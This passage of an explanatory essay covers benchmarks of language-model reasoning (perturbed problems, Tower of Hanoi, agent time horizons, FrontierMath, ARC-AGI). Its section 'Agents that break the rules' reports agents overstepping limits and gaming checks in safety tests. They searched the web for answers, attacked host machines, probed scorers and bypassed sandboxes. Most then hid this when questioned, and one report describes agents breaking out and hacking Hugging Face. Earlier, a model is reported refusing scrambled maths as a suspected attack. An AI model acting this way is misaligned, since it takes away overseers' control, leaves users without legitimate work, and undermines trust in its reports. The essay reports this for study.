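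The rerun used the version of GPT-4o that was available when Apple published its study, so the model's recovery must come from the change in questions. Much of the 2024 result seems to have measured whether models assume that a questioner mentions a detail for a reason. But the filter may also have been too generous to the models, because an AI checker is likely to call a detail ambiguous in the same cases where it would mislead an AI solver. Some of Apple's examples were also hardly ambiguous. When a question asked what Liam should pay now and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the bill.

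### Scrambled exams

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote the text of problems from AIME, the high school exam in OpenAI's charts for o1, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reversed the order of the words, some alternated the words of two problems, and some laid out the letters on a grid. The prompts explained how to decode the text.

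GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. Some of the open models' losses may come from a limit on answer length, because unfinished answers counted as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

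Gemini's average combines very different scores on two layouts. On the 2024 exam, it solved 99% of problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. A person with a pencil would find the two layouts about equally easy. Text in rows is far more common in training data, so this looks like the effect McCoy and colleagues found in ciphers.

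By 2026, the leading models could handle new names and numbers in grade-school problems, and clearly irrelevant details rarely misled them. They still had some trouble with unusual forms of text, though much less than in 2023, and many open models had a great deal of trouble. Newer versions of the method are designed to avoid the flaws of earlier ones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses a second model to confirm that each inserted sentence is irrelevant. *ReverseMath* (2026) makes new problems by inverting old ones. For the kiwi problem, this might mean giving the total and asking how many Oliver picked on Saturday, so a memorized answer to the original wouldn't help.

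### Puzzles with more and more moves

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), kept the rules of a problem fixed and increased its length. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

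Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but its accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew. The accuracy of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models also fell to nearly zero on every puzzle beyond some size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better even when the prompt gave them the algorithm to follow.

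*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test wrongly used the length of a solution to measure difficulty, since each Hanoi move is trivial once the player knows the rule. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models were very accurate when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the test also contained a plainer mistake, because some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution.

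In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger River Crossing cases and all Hanoi stacks above 12 disks. They pointed out that most failures came long before a model reached its output limit. In Hanoi with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves.

The program shows that the models knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi, though they may have remembered it because it is a textbook exercise. It does not show that they could carry out the method by hand, which was the complaint. How much this matters depends on the goal, since people don't usually think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet to add up a long column. The River Crossing result is harder to dismiss because the solution takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger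 versions of that puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the models' performance would again depend on how familiar the puzzle was.

### From 1% errors to a 37% success rate

The Hanoi failures resemble a prediction by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years. Suppose each step of an answer has a probability e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting through n steps is then

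(1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, the model succeeds 37% of the time over 100 steps and 0.004% of the time over 1,000. LeCun considers this a flaw that developers cannot fix without a major redesign. If he is right, language models cannot become reliable at long tasks without that redesign.

The same formula also gives reason for optimism. Success falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. On a benchmark of single steps, that improvement would appear only as a rise from 99% to 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete grows very quickly.

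LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested long execution by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. Models made more mistakes when their context included their earlier mistakes, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. This makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. Larger models showed the effect too, but reasoning before each answer reduced it and let models complete much longer tasks.

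Even unrelated earlier work can interfere. In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on it as the number of earlier problems grew. In the middle and later layers of the models the team examined, 10% to 16.5% of attention still went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. One remedy is to remove the earlier work from the model's view. *LEAD* (2026), a successor to the Apple study, uses the Tower of Hanoi and a game with checkers. In one of its procedures, the model sees only the current position, writes one move and the new position, and then starts afresh.

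The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error. If a model catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the effective error rate is e(1 − c). With 1% errors and 90% of them repaired, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Models do correct themselves, but far less often than that in the available tests. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still reached the right answer after at least one detected failure. On tasks that need step-by-step computation, reasoning models did so two to three times as often as ordinary ones. But on a set of visual puzzles they recovered only 23% of the time, and on one logic test the ordinary models recovered more often.

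So both assumptions are false. Errors cluster, which hurts performance, but models can repair some of them. We can't tell from the formula alone which effect is larger, though results on long tasks might show it.

### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to read METR's data on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he supposed that an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, as measured in human working time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon. If T is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

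S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Setting S to 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, agents would take nearly a year to go from a 50% success rate on a given task to 80%, and about three and a half years to go from 50% to 99%.

Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In METR's later figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about ten times shorter. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks, and succeed more often on long ones, than a constant risk of failure would predict.

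A more flexible curve fits better:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ sets how the risk changes with time. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and at about 0.37 for people. The model values imply 80% horizons between 3.5 and 6.6 times shorter than 50% horizons, close to what Kwa and colleagues measured. Ord has since withdrawn his hypothesis and now thinks the risk declines during a task.

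An agent's risk of failure may seem to decline during a task because the agent settles in and corrects itself, which would be good news for proponents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall with each extra hour, although it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original essay. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run the same agent on the same task many times, because a horizon curve combines results from many different tasks.

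The shape of the curve therefore cannot show whether agents recover from their mistakes, but there is some direct evidence that they do. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted much better after a mistake, whereas an older version of GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

Difficult mathematics can reveal compounding errors, because one false step can invalidate pages of work. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

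Suppose every solution takes 100 steps, all of which must be right. A score of 5% then corresponds to an unrepaired error in about 3% of steps, and a score of 97.6% to an error in about 0.024%, a rate over 100 times lower. The real change in reliability was probably smaller, since models in 2025 must often have failed for lack of an idea rather than because of a slip. Still, a score of 97.6% would be almost impossible if step-by-step text prediction had a permanent error rate anywhere near 1% per step. AI has since produced solutions to famous open problems, which are further evidence against such a limit.

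Mathematics also suits reasoning training especially well, and results in other areas are less consistent. According to a commentary by the software company noze on the figures for Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. This comparison applies the altered-problem method to a 2026 model. The 61-point drop is too large to ignore, although, as with GSM-Symbolic, it may reflect both memorization and greater difficulty.

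### Agents that break the rules

Agents have also begun to fail by cheating, which has little to do with faulty logic. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" in a target system. Some models searched the web for the solution, attacked the machine that hosted them or probed the scoring software for the answer.

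According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Most models did not admit it when questioned afterwards. These rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

The methods of cheating also differed by developer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models bypassed the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in.

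Models that exceed their assigned scope can do harm outside a test. FBC News reported that OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July 2026, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they act on targets they don't have permission to touch. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in simulated office work.

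The drop from 48% to zero in one generation is impressive, but the test was a response to a known incident, and a developer can train against a failure it already knows about. A commentary on the forum LessWrong objected more broadly that OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment (how well its behavior matches what people intend) rest on tests of everyday use.

### An old error or a new one

One explanation is that these are old errors in a new setting. A grader that checks only the final result gives full credit for a stolen flag, much as most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know." A model answering an exam question in a single reply has no chance to probe scoring software or attack a host machine, but an agent that works for hours has many, so the share of tasks with a violation could rise even while the rate per step falls.

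If that is right, developers can reduce the errors by changing what training rewards, and there is some evidence for this. AISI, quoted in The Decoder, found that cheating depends substantially on the training techniques "and not just raw capability." The drop from 48% to zero in OpenAI's scope test is also consistent with this. Language models would then pass this part of the test, because the errors shrink when developers work on them.

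Some of this behavior takes skill, which is the argument for calling it a new kind of error. GPT-3 could not have broken out of a secure test and hacked another company. Every technical step in such an attack may be correct, and the mistake is the decision to attack. Making fewer arithmetic mistakes does not show that a model would decide differently, so the record on FrontierMath would not be evidence that this problem will also be solved. For first-step reasoning, this would mean that the remaining problems are no longer the kind that the approach has already solved.

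Searching the web for a solution fits the first explanation better, and the break-in at Hugging Face fits the second, so both are probably partly true. Either way, these errors are harder to repair than a wrong step in a proof. Repairing an error requires a check that detects it, but a successful cheat passes the check, and if the agent doesn't report its shortcut, the user has no reason to look for one.

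## ARC-AGI: tests built to resist memorization

Changing the names and numbers in a word problem leaves most of it familiar. A stricter test uses unpublished problems, each with its own rule. A method that only retrieves and recombines what it has seen should do well on familiar problems but fail on these, while a method that can work out a new rule should do well on both. If that is right, then by Bayes' rule, passing such a test is good evidence that a method is not a dead end, because a dead-end method would probably fail.

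The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, began in 2019. Language models needed about five years to do well on the first version, about one year on the second and about six months on the third. Hardly anyone disputes the scores, but people disagree about how much of the work the models did themselves.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

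Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a particular task. Beating people at Go reveals little about how a program would cope with a game it had never played, because its developers can give it skill at Go through millions of practice games. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the puzzles, defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a student who reaches a certain standard at chess after 50 games is more intelligent than one who needs 5,000, even though they end up playing equally well.

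The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a different target from doing nearly all human cognitive work, which a developer could in principle achieve by training a model separately for every occupation, at enormous expense. But jobs keep changing, and a model that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would need far less of that training.

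Comparing learning fairly requires everyone to start with similar knowledge. The puzzles therefore assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another and that small collections can be counted. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says children usually have these ideas before age four.

Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids, with up to 30 rows and 30 columns per grid. A hidden rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to draw the output.

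Here is a made-up puzzle in the same format. In the first pair, the input has the gray outlines of a large rectangle and a small one with a gap in its side, plus a red cell in the corner. The output is the same except that red fills the large rectangle. Several rules would explain this, such as "fill the largest shape," "fill shapes with red" or "fill closed shapes with the color in the corner." In the second pair, the small rectangle is closed, the large one has the gap and the corner cell is blue. In the output, blue fills the small rectangle, which eliminates the first two rules.

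The test input has two closed L-shaped outlines, a square with a gap, and a yellow corner cell. The answer is to fill both Ls with yellow. Neither demonstration pair contained an L or two closed shapes, so copying the demonstrations would not work. Most people would solve this in seconds. A language model usually gets the grids as rows of digits, which makes it much harder to see that a shape is closed.

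### Hidden puzzles and the cost of an answer

Anyone can practice on the 400 public training puzzles. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, withholds other puzzles for scoring. The second version of the benchmark has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one semi-private and one private. ARC Prize tests commercial models, including the leading language models, on the semi-private set, which is slightly less secure because the puzzles are sent to the developers' servers, where they could leak. Competition entries run offline on the private set.

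A system can't look up the answers to hidden puzzles, but it can still find them by brute force. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the demonstrations. This method requires little learning but a lot of computation, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Competition entries have had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

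The amount of reasoning models use can vary widely even on a single puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe one that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Five years to beat the first version

GPT-3 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, and in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Larger pretraining runs had lowered models' loss but barely raised their scores on these puzzles. Other methods did better, and one entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on each puzzle's demonstrations before the network answers.

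In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated." OpenAI had included public training puzzles in o3's training, as the rules allowed.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper attributes this jump to reasoning at the time of answering. It reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although they were far larger than GPT-3. These puzzles are therefore a rare case where whether GPT-3 was a first step depends on what "approach" means. It was a first step toward solving them if the approach includes reasoning training, because o3 started from a pretrained model, but not if the approach is only pretraining ever larger networks. On the Word in Context test, by contrast,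 a larger network was enough.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the falling price of a solution

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after o3's result. The new test used the same grid format but combined more rules in each puzzle. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved.

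Reasoning models that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 scored in the low single figures on ARC-AGI-2. What o3 had learned did not carry over to longer puzzles in the same format. A skeptic would expect this from a method that depends on familiarity, but scores soon rose.

The 2025 competition ended in November with a winning score of 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle. The winners, an Nvidia team called NVARC, had trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many generated puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model, scored 31% at 81 cents per puzzle. The startup Poetiq raised that to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with a harness that made the model check and revise its answers. In December, Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

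In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% (ARC Prize, *Results*). Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and all the winning programs are open source (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's result is the hardest to attribute to leaked questions, because the program ran offline on puzzles that no developer had received.

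### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo, or click any cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. A player might press a key, notice that one block has moved, guess that they control it, and then look for somewhere to take it. Later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced.

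An in-house studio designed the games to be unlike existing video games and unlike each other. To compare two games, its staff asked whether a single program that played both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. Random play also had to win less than once in 10,000 tries, except on the introductory levels.

Humans set the standard for the score. Ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the one in the middle, or just above, as the baseline. The model's score for a level is then

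(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline on a level.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Suppose that the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model takes 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 6.25% and 0, so its score for the game is

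(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 17%

The model finished four of the five levels but scored only 17%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions also makes progress look more sudden, as all-or-nothing scoring does for some emergent abilities. A model that finishes every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8%, and reducing that to 1.26 times would raise its score to 62.7%.

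The scores at launch were low because the models failed nearly all the levels, not because they finished them slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it completes is worth at least 4%, and a model that slowly completed every level would average at least that much.

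| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Grid puzzle | Longer grid puzzle | Game without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7 minutes per attempt |
| Early language model scores | Near zero (GPT-3) | Low single figures | 0.5% or less |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Best score by late November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

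ARC Prize often points out that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this describes the testers as a group. A game counts as solvable even if eight of its ten testers failed it. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. The 100% mark is closer to what a capable person does on a good day. That suits the test's goal fairly well, but it means a system described as "below human level" could still outscore the average tester.

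### What the model remembers between moves

The most serious dispute about ARC-AGI-3 concerns memory. At launch, ARC Prize chose to test leading models with almost no harness. Each model was told in a short prompt that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, and whatever it wrote in its reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize argued that a truly general system would not need outside help designed for a particular task.

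Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write code to search a record of its past moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that a harness built around known games does not carry over to unknown ones, so a high score might reflect the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

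Under this policy, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the lead to better reasoning. Opus 5 was the first model to translate some of the games into algebraic notation, and it solved five games that no earlier model had solved.

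OpenAI replied five days later. Its staff had been puzzled by Sol's poor results because the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished Pokémon FireRed. It had also beaten a random daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended but, as a sequel, is only partly new. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's earlier study of such failures, prompted OpenAI to look through Sol's attempts.

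OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's lower scores before the change to two features of the test setup. The setup discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol gradually lost the record of its moves.

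OpenAI's staff turned on two settings that the company also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. One keeps the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The original test was therefore partly measuring how well a model plays after losing its earlier reasoning and the start of the conversation.

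Chollet mostly accepted this. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contains knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that a developer offers all its customers and did not create for ARC-AGI-3. He called it "a potential parity issue" that developers might then use different settings, but accepted this if they reported the settings and the cost.

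ARC Prize now reports results from two setups, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had turned on the same two features for Sol.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
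|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Earlier scores suggest that the model itself contributed to GPT-6 Astra's result, contrary to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), which appeared when the September results came out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning retained and its history compacted. GPT-6 Astra, with the same two features, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize designed to be harder. The harness cannot explain that difference, because both models had the same kind of memory. OpenAI's score on the Standard setup also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September, which the Provider Adapter cannot explain either.

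The harness still adds between 16 and 48 percentage points to each model's score in the table. Fable 5.2 loses the least when it has to rely on notes. This could mean that Anthropic's model writes better notes, or just that OpenAI and Google train their models to depend more on retained reasoning.

The argument over harnesses therefore affects the dates more than the overall result. The best Standard score, measured on ARC Prize's own setup, rose from 0.5% in March to 30.2% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in November. That change is nearly as large as the one seen when results from other harnesses are included.

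### Who supplies the method

Other harnesses provide much more than memory. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, introduced Schema. This harness requires a model to decide which parts of the screen are objects, write the rules of the game as a program and check the program's predictions against what happened. The model plans its moves only after doing this, using the program as a simulator.

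On the 25 public games, Schema scored 98.98% with a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same parameters, Sol scored 13.3% on these games when its reasoning was discarded and 38.3% when it had a working memory. In Schema, people had also told it how to investigate a game. Sol had most of the abilities it needed, but it did not use them in the right order by itself.

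Schema's scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher level of effort or a stronger model, and kept the better result. A player facing a hidden test could not do that, because it would not know its score. The public games are also easier, and designers can study them in advance. To demonstrate the problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. The same caution applies to the score in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, where the agent wrote 734 scripts while playing 25 games.

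Two months after Schema, the model needed much less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play, though neither of ARC Prize's harnesses included instructions to do this. Skeptics could say that people supplied the missing part in Schema, as in a package check built into a harness, but that objection is weaker for Astra. ARC Prize had predicted in March that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the models, as had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became o1.

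Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On the Standard harness, it cost less to run at maximum effort ($26,098 for a score of 62.7%) than at medium effort ($48,090 for 38.6%), the reverse of the usual pattern for test-time compute. At maximum effort, Astra reasoned longer before each move but needed fewer moves, which lowered the total cost. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817.

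That is about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or $13 to $21 per game. If efficiency includes money, as it does for the grid puzzles, Astra was still roughly 20 times less efficient than an ordinary person. However, the price of an ARC-AGI-2 solution fell quickly once models could find one, and the same may happen here.

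### Training for the format

A hidden test is good evidence only if its problems are sufficiently different from those the model has trained on. Chollet and colleagues believe that the grid puzzles stopped meeting this condition in 2025. Without stealing any answers, developers could ask a model to write new puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle would resemble one the model had practiced, so the model could rely on memorized patterns and would have little left to work out during the test.

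The direct evidence is a short passage of reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colors, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors that the public version of the puzzles uses for those numbers. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material and recognized the format from the numbers alone.

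This shows familiarity with ARC, but not how much the familiarity helped. The color code appears in public software and in years of online discussion, so a model could have learned it without training on any generated puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure its effect on the scores. NVARC's winning entry is better evidence that training on generated puzzles raises scores, since the team openly relied on them to get a small model to 24%.

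The gap between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggests that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't measure a general ability to adapt to something new. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. But the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration and a long memory, and Sol's low score was partly a result of the setup, so overtraining on puzzles cannot explain the whole drop.

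ARC-AGI-3 was designed to make such training less useful. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the hidden ones mostly use different mechanics. But developers can still build thousands of games in the same format and train on them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises to discount it "to the extent possible." Little discounting is possible, however, because leading labs rarely describe their training data in detail.

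We therefore do not know how much of the rise between July and November came from practice on similar games. Three companies passed 97% within ten weeks of each other, which could reflect a general improvement in reasoning or a race to beat a well-publicized benchmark. Smaller models provide weak evidence that practice alone was not enough. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8% in October, a month before Fable 5.2 reached 97.7%. If practice were enough, we would expect Anthropic to have given Haiku the same practice and Haiku to have scored higher. But Anthropic may not have done so, or Haiku may have been too small to benefit.

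### High scores from very small programs

Some programs that do well on the grid puzzles could not be early versions of general AI, so a good score does not prove that a system is one.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It guesses the output grid, then improves the guess in up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of the demonstrations and uses that to fill in the missing grid. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card, and it solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small network that took an hour and a half to train from scratch.

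In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that solves puzzles by searching for short rules, without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. When they combined it with NVARC's network, the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, more than either had scored alone.

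Results on the games are similar. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried as many of them as it could. In March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5% on the full benchmark. According to Faisal, the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, which is higher than GPT-6 Astra's Standard score, although the competition uses a different set of hidden games.

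In the Bayes example, these programs should raise our estimate of the probability that a dead end passes the test. A 7-million-parameter network that can only fill in grids scored nine times as high on ARC-AGI-1 as GPT-4o, but that doesn't suggest it was closer than GPT-4o to doing an accountant's job. So a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence that the system that produced it isn't a dead end.

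But the inference depends on how the system passed the test. The small programs succeed because people who had studied the puzzle format designed them around it, so their success is evidence of the designers' understanding. Language models also write software and prove theorems, and if one can solve the puzzles without special preparation, a narrow trick is a much less likely explanation. This distinction underlies both ARC Prize's rule against custom harnesses and the worry about generated training puzzles. A language model that has practiced on millions of these puzzles is, for this test, closer to a specialized program.

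The small programs have not yet matched the leading models on ARC-AGI-2. The best network of this kind in 2026 had 76 million parameters and scored 35.69%, compared with 95.8% for GPT-6.2. Harder puzzles separate the two groups, or at least did while the puzzles were new.

### Replacing a test once models beat it

Models now score close to the maximum on all three versions, and ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention with tasks that require new ideas. An obvious objection is that if every version models beat is replaced by one they fail, critics will always have a low score to point to, and no result could ever count as success.

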